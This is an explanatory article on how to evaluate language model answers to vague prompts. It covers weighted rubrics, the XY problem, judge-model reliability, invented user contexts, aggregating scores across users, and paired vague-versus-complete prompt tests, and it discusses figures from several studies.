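The rubric below is for "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July", an example prompt from Yang and colleagues, and adapts several criteria from their travel list. Stated criteria come from the user's words. Implied criteria cover things that almost any traveller would need or be annoyed to find missing, and optional criteria cover things only some would want. A weight of 1 means nice to have and 3 means essential, following a scale that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used when testing *Autorubric*, their software for scoring answers with rubrics.

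| Type | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Gives a plan for seven days | 3 |
| Stated | Keeps every stop in China | 3 |
| Implied | Tells the traveller to check visa or entry rules | 3 |
| Implied | Warns about July heat or rain where it could disrupt a suggested activity | 2 |
| Implied | Leaves realistic time to travel between stops | 2 |
| Implied | States what it assumes about budget and interests, or asks | 2 |
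| Optional | Suggests trains or other public transport | 1 |
| Optional | Offers an alternative for a different taste or fitness level | 1 |
| Penalty | Presents a guess about the traveller as fact | −2 |

An answer's score is the sum of the weights it earns, minus any penalty, divided by the 17 points available. An answer that misses only the visa reminder scores 14/17 (82%), and one that misses only the two optional criteria scores 15/17 (88%). Without weights, the first answer would score higher, with 7/8 compared to 6/8 for the second.

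Weights alone can't stop an answer that fails an essential requirement from scoring well. A polished seven-day plan for Japan could also score 82%, since it fails only one criterion. Judge models make the same mistake when they combine criteria themselves. In one RubricBench case, the answer had to name a real National Football League quarterback. The judge marked both answers as failing this criterion, then chose the one with an invented player because it met the other four. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring any answer that fails an essential criterion as zero.

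Conditional criteria need a third verdict, "not applicable", besides "met" and "not met". If the user says they live in Shanghai, the visa criterion doesn't apply, and the evaluator should take its three points out of the total. Yang and colleagues instructed their judge model to count a requirement that didn't apply as met. Under that rule, if half the prompts were about domestic trips, a model that never mentioned visas would score 50% on visa reminders.

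A reply that consists only of questions fails the first criterion, which is reasonable here because the user can easily correct a draft plan. But the evaluator should accept such a reply from an assistant that books the trip.

### How often models meet requirements they were not given

Some implied criteria are hardly worth including, because every model meets them. Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of which implied criteria models miss. It covered three tasks (giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions), with 20 requirements and 200 example inputs for each. Prompts stated ten consecutive requirements from a task's list, with each prompt starting at a different point in the list, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. The researchers could then compare how often models met a requirement when it was stated and when it was not. Python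 scripts or a judge model checked the answers, and the judge agreed with human checks 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which the three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met it by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. They met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases overall. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements. The last figure may be too high, because requirements that did not apply counted as met. Models also met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' own prompts without being told, so developers may not need to write many of them down. A rubric will distinguish between models better if most of its implied criteria concern special cases.

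The team then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to see how switching to a newer model affects results. Most results stayed stable or improved, but when a requirement was unstated, 5.9% of results fell by more than 20%. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to give answers that were easy to skim. Someone who tests only what the prompt mentions will miss such changes, so an evaluator should keep unstated requirements in the rubric even after a model has met them all.

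Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a reliable solution. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also missed others that had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Two automatic methods that scored candidate prompts against the full list of requirements raised performance by 4.8% on average. One did so partly by deleting requirements that the model already met, which shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

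These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Even within the study, o3-mini guessed about a fifth more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3. The weakness on conditional requirements may persist in newer models, because a model must recognize that a special case applies before handling it. Yang and colleagues published their code and data, so evaluators can repeat the comparison on the models they use.

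### When the literal request differs from the goal

Sometimes a user makes a clear request for the wrong thing. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which someone wants X, assumes that Y will achieve it and asks only about Y. *XYBench* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, gives the example of someone who asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off their cupcakes. The cupcakes are still warm, so thicker frosting won't solve the problem.

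The benchmark has 8,115 such questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 6,272 of them (77%) from WikiHow guides, although Ai2 calls the whole set "real-world questions". Another 1,557 come from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 184 from its sister sites and 102 from the researchers' own collection. In the accompanying paper, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) report human checks of the labels that record what each user asked for and what they wanted. All the labels were right for 84.0% of the sampled Stack Overflow questions but only 68.5% of the WikiHow ones, so the Stack Overflow results deserve more trust.

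XYBench has three measures. The first records separately whether an answer contains a solution to the literal request and whether it contains one for the underlying goal. The second records which of the two the answer mainly discusses. The third records whether the answer steers the user towards the goal and away from the mistaken approach.

On Stack Overflow questions, five models included a solution for the underlying goal in 59–71% of their answers, compared with 67% of the top human answers. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 71%. But the models focused on the underlying goal in only 35–41% of their answers, compared with 55% of the top human answers. For example, a model might write several paragraphs about buying a stronger vacuum cleaner and only briefly suggest checking the hose for a clog.

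The comparison somewhat favours the human answers, because Ai2 used the highest-scored ones to infer the user's goal. The judge model was least reliable on emphasis, where it agreed with two human reviewers 74–80% of the time, compared with at least 97.5% on whether a solution was present. Random errors in judging emphasis would tend to hide a difference between people and models, but a consistent bias against long answers with many alternatives could exaggerate one.

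Yerukola and colleagues also asked models to choose between two answers. The models picked the one that focused on the goal 71–84% of the time, which suggests that they often recognise a better answer than the one they write. Adding a line to the prompt that asked models to correct misconceptions raised the rate at which they identified them by 10 to 22 percentage points on Stack Overflow, but hardly changed what the answers focused on. An evaluator who wants to know whether users will notice the right advice therefore needs criteria for both emphasis and content.

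### When redirecting becomes presumptuous

XYBench excludes questions for which a literal answer was good enough, so it can't detect the opposite failure, in which a model second-guesses a request it should have taken literally. A model that did this with every request could score very well on it and still be exhausting to use.

A programmer might ask how to extract data from an XML file with a regular expression, a kind of search pattern. An XML parser is usually the better tool, since these patterns break easily on nested tags. But the programmer may already know about parsers and be working in a text editor whose search box accepts only patterns. A good answer would explain the problem, recommend a parser and still supply a pattern that works for simple files. Even among the top human answers in XYBench, 45% did not focus mainly on the underlying goal, although someone had raised the XY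 problem in each of those discussions.

A model should redirect a user only when the prompt contains evidence of what the user wants and there is good reason to think the user's method won't achieve it. Disliking the user's choice is not enough. For example, a user who asks for a beef stew recipe hasn't made a mistake, so the model shouldn't suggest lentils instead.

The case for redirecting is stronger when the literal answer could hurt someone. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues) notes that patients' questions often contain false assumptions, and that safe medical communication usually means addressing the assumption and then the patient's situation, instead of answering the original question. If someone asks how many days of antibiotics will clear a cold, any number would be a bad answer, because antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds.

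To catch both failures, an evaluator can mix in control questions that deserve a literal answer and report how often the model redirects in each group. The questions XYBench filtered out, 223 of 1,780 from Stack Overflow and 30 of 214 from sister sites, might be a good source of controls. A model that redirects on 60% of the mistaken requests is distinguishing them from the controls only if it redirects on far fewer of the controls, such as 5%.

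### Rubrics as the weak point

Writing criteria by hand is slow, so many evaluators ask a model to do it. RubricBench shows how much this can weaken the evaluation. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one, and each prompt has a human-written rubric, usually with four to six criteria. Zhang and colleagues asked judge models to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

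GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 82.9% of the time with human-written rubrics, 54.6% with its own, and 51.5% with none. Guessing would get 50%, so its own rubrics helped very little. The gap between human and generated rubrics was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven judges, and generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't close it. A few well-chosen criteria helped more than a long list. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria sampled from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% using complete rubrics of its own.

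These accuracy figures are lower than an evaluator should expect in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. The difference between the two kinds of rubric is more informative than either score.

Generated rubrics tended to miss what people considered essential. Across five methods, they recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable, but a bad one can reverse a result, as happened with the savings question. The generated rubric for that question checked whether the arithmetic was right for whatever rate the answer assumed. Using it, the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% and rejected one that asked for the real rate. Evaluators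 who use generated rubrics for vague prompts may therefore reward models for guessing without saying so.

Human-written tests can be flawed too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a coding benchmark it had cleaned up in 2024. The company found that test material had leaked into training data and that some tests were too narrow or too wide. A test is too narrow if it rejects a correct solution for being different from the expected one, and too wide if it checks for something the task didn't mention. For the China trip, requiring a visit to Beijing would be too narrow, and requiring advice for solo travellers would be too wide.

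Raters can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check reports from three AI research systems against 931 expert-written criteria. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, with rates of 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis and 14–15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. Such disagreement can affect the conclusion. Both judges ranked Gemini's system above OpenAI's, but the difference was statistically significant for only one judge.

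In a separate test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On graded scales for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time, but was within one step 85–93% of the time. It caught only 14% of the answers labelled too long. The raters in both tests were models, so human raters might disagree about different criteria.

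An evaluator can often fix a disputed criterion by making it more specific. "Critically analyses the evidence" leaves each rater to decide how much criticism is enough, while "names at least one weakness of the main study" is much easier to check. The second version is also easier to satisfy with a token remark about sample size, so raters may agree more while measuring less of what the evaluator cared about. Before adopting the new wording, the evaluator can read several passing answers to check whether they contain useful criticism.

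## Giving raters the missing context

A rubric for "Is coffee good for you?" has to suit everyone who might ask. An evaluator can instead tell raters who is asking, for example someone with hypertension, and have them judge the answers for that person. Malaviya and colleagues call this contextualized evaluation. They used language models to generate the missing context because collecting varied context from real people is hard at scale.

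### Building the context

The context consists of follow-up questions and answers, as if the model had asked the user for details before replying. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and decides whether context would help. If so, it writes up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a Swiss holiday, it might ask about the budget and offer "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury".
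2. Three models check each question, and the evaluator keeps it only if all three call it important.
3. A model picks one answer to each question, so that together they describe one consistent person.
4. The evaluator shows these questions and answers to the rater, to the model under test, or to both.

Different answers should call for different replies, as with a model's own clarifying questions. The answer sets should also be realistic and cover enough of the possibilities.

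GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both generated and checked the contexts. All three models had agreed that context would help with 1,881 of the prompts, and these ended up with an average of 9.32 questions each. Malaviya and colleagues then asked 251 people to check the contexts for 154 prompts, with three people per prompt. Most raters considered 76% of the questions important. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

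All three models had approved these questions, so by human standards their unanimous approval was wrong about a quarter of the time. An unimportant question may lead a rater to mark an answer down for ignoring it. With a test set of a few hundred prompts, a person can read the questions and delete the bad ones.

### Three settings

| Setting | Model sees context | Rater sees context | What it measures |
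|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | No | No | Which answer raters prefer for whatever user they imagine |
| Implicit context discovery | No | Yes | Which users a model's default answer suits |
| Adaptive evaluation | Yes | Yes | How well a model adapts its answer to a known user |

Malaviya and colleagues didn't test the remaining combination, in which only the model sees the context. The results would be hard to interpret, since a rater who doesn't know the user has hypertension may think an answer spends too long on blood pressure.

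The right setting depends on the product. Implicit context discovery is closer to what people experience if an assistant starts every conversation knowing nothing about the user, while adaptive evaluation suits an assistant that remembers earlier conversations or has a user profile. Wen and colleagues use a version of implicit context discovery without invented context. They remove details from a complete question, give the agent the shortened version and score the agent's report against the original.

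### Effects on win rates

The experiment compared three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time. Five judge models rated each pair on all 1,881 prompts. Neither model under test served as a judge, because judge models tend to favour their own answers. Three people rated each of 100 prompts per pair in each setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Raters who had context first marked which of the user's stated needs each answer met and then gave an overall preference.

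The table gives the percentage of prompts won by the first and second model in each pair, followed by ties. It leaves out prompts on which no option had a majority.

| Pair | Who saw the context | Human raters | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40 v 49, 11 tied | 39 v 53, 8 tied |
| | Rater | 41 v 51, 9 tied | 54 v 46, under 1 tied |
| | Model and rater | 53 v 33, 14 tied | 68 v 32, under 1 tied |
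| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 59 v 38, 4 tied | 47 v 47, 6 tied |
| | Rater | 46 v 36, 18 tied | 45 v 55, under 1 tied |
| | Model and rater | 56 v 24, 20 tied | 75 v 24, under 1 tied |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 39 v 54, 7 tied | 55 v 39, 6 tied |
| | Rater | 37 v 50, 13 tied | 47 v 53, under 1 tied |
| | Model and rater | 49 v 34, 16 tied | 64 v 36, under 1 tied |

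When models acted as judges, GPT-4o lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash by 39% to 53% without the added context and won by 68% to 32% with it. These are 2024 models, so the figures show how the method can change a comparison, not which models are best now.

The human ranking also reversed, but the shift was smaller and the evidence for a reversal is weak. Without context, Gemini 1.5 Flash led by only 40 wins to 33. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. The human ratings suggest that GPT-4o gained from context, but they don't establish that it was behind without it.

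When only the rater saw the context, human raters preferred the same model as before in all three pairs. The judge models reversed their preference in two pairs and went from an almost exact tie to favouring Llama in the third. So only the judge models provide evidence that context can change the winner when the answers stay the same.

Part of the judge models' shift may come from a change in their instructions. Without context, they were asked only which response was better. With context, they were told to choose the response that incorporated more of the constraints and gave the most relevant and complete answer. An evaluator can separate the effect of the context from that of the instructions by adding a condition that supplies the context but keeps the original question.

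The different instructions would also help explain the ties. Counting how many of about nine constraints each answer meets rarely produces a tie, and ties among judge models almost disappeared. Among people, ties rose in five of the six comparisons, reaching 20% for Claude and Llama when everyone had the context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people often have no clear preference when both answers fit the user well.

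*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) also found large shifts with newer models. Judge models compared answers to coding problems from the viewpoint of four invented users, one of them a beginner. When the judges took the beginner's viewpoint but the models saw the original problem, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. It won 77% when the prompt was also rewritten as a beginner might put it. Neutral rewording left it at 6%, so rephrasing alone didn't cause the change. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor.

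Two Qwen models did not show the effect and stayed at 54% for the beginner before and after the rewriting. Human raters agreed with the judge models 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the study had only eight human comparisons for the rewritten ones, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive. As in the earlier experiment, the evidence for the large flip depends on judge models.

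### Effects on agreement and on raters' reasons

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of raters who chose the majority option, which is well above zero even when raters guess. Context raised agreement among human raters by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Only one of the six gains was statistically significant, the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% for Claude and Llama when both model and rater had the context. For judge models, the gains ranged from 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all six were significant.

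The human study used 100 prompts per pair and could easily have missed a real gain of three or four points, so its results don't rule out that context helps people agree. But they also don't support Malaviya and colleagues' claim, in a blog post, that context significantly improves agreement among both human and AI evaluators.

Human agreement was higher on prompts where one answer met more of the constraints in the context than the other, at 77–83% compared with 71–76% for all prompts in the same settings. The paper reports larger gains of 9 to 15 points for this subset, but its baseline figures are identical to those for the judge models, so those gains aren't reliable enough to quote.

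Higher agreement means the ratings are more reliable but not necessarily more valid, since raters would probably also agree more if they all received the same wrong context.

Context also changed the reasons raters gave. The share of explanations about style, length, tone or formatting fell by 5–7 points, and more explanations concerned relevance, correctness and completeness. This is encouraging, but raters asked to check an answer against the user's needs would be expected to mention those needs more often.

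### Which users default answers suit

Raters can judge the same default answer for different kinds of users, which shows whom it suits best. Malaviya and colleagues did this for twelve attributes, including expertise, age, income and culture. For each attribute, they chose up to 1,000 prompts where it mattered but the user hadn't mentioned it. GPT-4o answered the prompts without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's relevance to each kind of user from 1 to 5.

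The default answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a possible bias towards users who are WEIRD, an acronym from psychology for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

People rated the answers to 75 of these prompts, 25 for each of three attributes. The correlation between their ratings and the judge model's was 0.651 for age, 0.531 for culture and 0.276 for income, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. The finding about income therefore depends almost entirely on Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings, which could reflect a stereotype of what people on low incomes need. The researchers say they would need stronger correlations to be confident in the overall pattern.

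They also tested whether GPT-4o served different users equally well once it knew about them. For each prompt, they subtracted the lowest rating for any kind of user from the highest, so ratings of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 would give a gap of 3. Gaps tended to be larger when users differed in preferred length, level of detail, gender or age group. Gemini 1.5 Pro was again the only rater.

### Averaging over possible users

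Once an evaluator has a score for each kind of user, they need a way to combine them. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, use the expected value:

expected quality = Σ p(context) × quality in that context

Here p(context) is the share of people typing this prompt who are in that situation, and the sum runs over all the situations. Suppose that answer A to the coffee question is an enthusiastic account of the benefits. It scores 5 for healthy users and 1 for users with hypertension. Answer B covers both benefits and risks and scores 4 for everyone. If a share h of the people who ask have hypertension, then

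quality of A = 5 × (1 − h) + 1 × h = 5 − 4h

quality of B = 4

A and B score the same when h is 25%. At 10%, A is better, with 4.6 against 4. At 40%, A scores 3.4 and B is better. The answers and the individual ratings are the same in both cases, so which answer is better depends entirely on who asks.

Pairwise votes would give a different result because they record which answer each person prefers but not how much the difference matters to them. If 40% of users have hypertension and everyone votes for the answer that suits them, A wins 60% of the votes despite its lower expected quality. B wins only if more than half of users have hypertension.

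*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem in the training of language models. It proves that the standard way of turning pairwise votes into scores ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. It also proves that when the context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by expected quality from votes alone. An evaluator who wants to rank answers by expected quality therefore needs numerical scores for each context.

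Pitis and colleagues also show where a comparison of two answers can go wrong. The error is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ Σ p(context) × rating error in that context + Σ estimated gap between the answers × error in p(context)

The first part comes from misjudging how much better one answer is for a given user, and the second from misjudging how common such users are. In the coffee example, suppose h is 30% but the evaluator assumes it is 15%. Even though every rating is correct, A appears to score 4.4 instead of 3.8, and the evaluator picks the wrong answer. Errors in the weights matter most when the answers' ratings differ widely, as they do for users with hypertension.

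Malaviya and colleagues didn't estimate these weights. Each prompt had one context, with answers chosen by GPT-4o, so their win rates are averages over the mix of users those choices imply. Real weights are hard to find. National health statistics describe the whole population, but people with hypertension may be more likely to ask about coffee. An evaluator who can't estimate h can still report that A is the better answer only if fewer than a quarter of the people asking have hypertension.

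### Invented users and real ones

The most obvious objection is that invented contexts may not resemble those of the people who use a model. Human raters found most of the answer sets realistic, but they judged whether a person could plausibly give each answer, not how many people would. Nine answers can also be plausible individually but unlikely to come from the same person.

Even an accurate description may leave out too much. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) tested whether judge models could predict a real person's preferences from a short description of that person. The models' agreement with the person's actual choices was low and inconsistent, but it rose above 80% when they reported high certainty. Other people did about as well as the models overall, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in judging on someone else's behalf.

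*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It introduces a research assistant that infers a researcher's profile from papers they have chosen and adapts its reports to that profile. The assistant did well in tests with synthetic users and judge models. Then 21 computer science researchers tried it on their own questions in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints included nine common kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For instance, some profiles presented a point from one or two papers as true of the researcher's work in general.

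Balepur and colleagues then gave four judge models the material the users had seen, a definition of each kind of error, and six worked examples. Even with this help, the judges predicted users' satisfaction no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. A different prompt or a specially trained judge might do better, and the study covers only one tool and one profession.

One reply is to base the context on what real people do, as *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) does. Its judge model agreed with the majority of human raters in 90% of cases. But the raters were graduate students working from the same profiles, so the figure doesn't show that the people the profiles were based on would have agreed.

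Another approach is to let the raters be the users. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked the better one. Nobody had to invent context because the participants knew what they wanted. However, a person paid to start a conversation may not care much about the answer, and an evaluator can't use this method on prompts collected from other people.

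For existing prompts, evaluators can compromise by recruiting raters who match the context. For example, people with high blood pressure can judge answers about coffee for users like themselves, and the evaluator can check whether their scores agree with those of raters who only read about the condition.

### Raters who count constraints

Raters given a list of nine facts about the user may treat it as a checklist. For example, if the user asking about coffee is an accountant who likes football and wants a short answer, a reply that mentions accountancy, football and brevity would meet all three constraints but be absurd.

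*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes how models already over-personalise, letting stored user preferences influence answers to unrelated questions. A rater who counts how many constraints an answer satisfies would reward this.

Judge models may be especially prone to such counting. *Puda* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with the average of eight people's scores on three measures and found correlations of only 0.45 to 0.53. It attributes the gap to the judge model keeping strictly to the written criteria while people relied on unwritten context. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

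Asking raters to score each quality separately doesn't guarantee careful judgement either. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found a strong halo effect when outsiders rated other people's conversations. Their scores for many of the supposedly separate qualities reflected one general impression.

The simplest remedy is to keep only the facts that should change the answer. The instructions can also avoid suggesting that more personalisation is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive and let them decide how much personalisation they wanted. When they repeated 75 comparisons in a second session, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). Open instructions may be closer to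 what users care about, but evaluators who use them should expect some noise.

One quick test of whether a rater uses context sensibly is to add an irrelevant fact and check that the scores stay the same. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) ran this test on judge models that rated safety, and irrelevant information made little difference to most of them. Relevant context improved the judges' accuracy on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another, so evaluators can't assume that context will help.

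In the second test, the evaluator gives the rater two contexts that should reverse the preference. Pitis and colleagues built thousands of such pairs. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class or a business competition, and each purpose favours a different essay. People chose the intended answer at least 95% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did so 90% of the time when the context was a single criterion, but only 75% when it described the user's situation. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but an evaluator can run the same test on a newer judge in an afternoon.

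### Users whom an average hides

If 10% of the people asking about coffee have hypertension, answer A ranks first with an average of 4.6, even though it scores 1 for those users. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the assistant leave the grants out. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

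*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how knowing about the user changes safety ratings of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, with and without the profile. Without it, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With it, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, but 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability.

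Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to the prompt so that the models could adapt their advice. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. No experts checked o3's ratings, and a judge model that reads about debt, illness and isolation may mark any advice down. The gap was in the same direction for all three models in both subjects, but its size is uncertain.

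Groups also differ when real users do the rating. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these differences are noise, but noise alone wouldn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

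Evaluators can report the score for each group next to the average and set a minimum score that an answer must reach for every group. Invented contexts, despite their faults, are useful for scoring small groups. A condition that affects 2% of users would appear about eight times in a random sample of 400 real conversations, but an evaluator who assigns the contexts can have raters judge all 400 answers for someone with that condition.

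Judging answers only by the worst-served group would favour long replies that try to cover every possible reader. A minimum score of 3 for every group would rule out answer A without encouraging such replies.

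## Testing vague prompts against complete ones, and testing clarifying questions

An evaluator can learn which users an answer about coffee suits by telling raters who asked the question. To find out how much missing information hurts a model's answers, the evaluator can give the same model both the vague prompt and a complete version that supplies the information. If the model succeeds only on the complete version, the missing information was probably the problem. If it fails on both, a lack of ability is the more likely cause.

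### Reading the two scores

Suppose a model gives satisfactory answers to 45% of the vague prompts and 65% of the complete ones. The 20-point difference is due to the missing information. The model still fails on 35% of the complete prompts. Most of these failures probably reflect the limits of its ability, though some may come from faulty success criteria or from "complete" prompts that still lack something.

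The 20 points are a net figure, so the evaluator should also match the results prompt by prompt. They might look like this:

| | Passes complete prompt | Fails complete prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passes vague prompt | 40% | 5% |
| Fails vague prompt | 25% | 30% |

Here the extra information helped on 25% of the prompts and hurt on 5%. Some of the harm will be chance, since a model's answers vary between runs, and some may occur because a longer prompt sets more requirements. Running every prompt several times helps separate these two causes. Matching each vague prompt with its complete version also makes the estimate more precise. With 400 prompts and the results above, the estimated difference is accurate to within about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 if the vague and complete prompts came from two unrelated sets of 400.

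The 20-point gap doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the model, because nobody can work out a stranger's holiday budget from "plan a trip for me". An evaluator can estimate how much of the gap good guessing would close by having an expert answer a sample of the vague prompts. Answers to both versions of a prompt must also meet the same user's needs, so a sensible answer to a different reading of the vague prompt counts as a failure. The 45% is therefore the share of answers that met the user's needs, and a larger share may have been reasonable.

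### What a rewrite adds

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) applied the paired design to real questions. Its benchmark, HAERAE-Vision, contains 653 questions with images from Korean online communities, each with an explicit rewrite. One person asked how to remove "this" from a ceiling, and the rewrite identifies it as the metal fitting left behind by a white hook-shaped hanger.

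The team tested about 40 models on the original questions (the exact number differs between versions of the paper). A judge model scored the answers against checklists of one to five items. Even the best models of the time scored below 50%. Six models also answered the rewrites, including these four:

| Model | Original | Rewrite | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 16% |
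| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 28% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the difficulty comes from under-specified questions rather than the models' ability. But for the three stronger models in the table, rewriting the questions removed less than a fifth of the shortfall, so most of their difficulty had other causes.

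The rewrites also supplied more than the users had left out. GPT-5.1 wrote them using web search and was told to describe the image in words. A question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one that named the video game and the quest they appear in. The user had already provided that information in the picture, so the gain comes from both missing context and help in recognising images. This may be why the smallest model gained most.

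The scores are also a poor guide to how models handle ordinary questions, because the team removed questions that three older models had answered well. In a pilot with 100 English questions, rewriting added only 3.2 to 6.6 points.

Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to 55.6%. Choi and colleagues argue that search can't compensate for under-specification, since GPT-5 scored 57.6% on the rewritten questions without it. However, search alone raised the score about four-fifths as much as rewriting did.

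Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the benchmark questions that their classifier had flagged as under-specified. Each model then answered questions that the other had rewritten. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score for matching the words of the reference answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%.

The rewriter saw the correct answers, which weakens this design. It was told to write a question that the reference answer would settle without dispute. Given "Who is the richest club in the championship?" and the answer Manchester City, a rewriter can pick whichever league and year make that answer correct, whatever the user meant. It can also add clues that no user would have included. Nobody reviewed the rewrites. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have become too easy and treat the gains as an upper bound.

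It is safer for someone who hasn't seen the answer to write the complete prompt, ideally the person who wrote the original prompt. If the rewriter must see an answer, the evaluator can test for leaks by giving the rewriter one that is wrong under every reading of the original prompt. If the answering model then gives that wrong answer, the rewrites are leaking answers.

### Removing details from complete prompts

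An evaluator can also start with complete prompts and remove details, so that they know exactly what is missing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built the VagueBench benchmark this way from real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article".

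Shortened prompts may not resemble the vague prompts people write. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten software bug reports and compared the results with real reports that annotators had found under-specified. The real reports contained more code snippets, error messages and unfinished sentences. Someone who writes a vague request may still paste in the line of code or error message that reveals the problem.

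The effect of an under-specified prompt also depends on which information the evaluator removes. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 48 computer tasks, each in one complete and six under-specified versions, for 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents that stopped to ask got no reply. Gaps in the context mainly increased the resources the agents used. When a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, was ambiguous or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points but compliance fell by 73.0, so an evaluator who scored only completion would have seen little effect.

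*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents that manage live software systems. It varies the clarity of the instruction while keeping the correct safe action fixed, and records separately whether an agent acted on the wrong target or did more than it should have.

### Letting the model ask

A model that notices a gap can ask about it, so a fuller test needs several turns. The evaluator hides some facts from the model, gives them to a simulated user and lets the model ask questions before it answers. The evaluator then scores the final answer against the same criteria as before. Together with the two earlier scores, this shows how much of the loss the questions recover:

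recovered share = (score with questions − score without) ÷ (score on complete prompts − score without)

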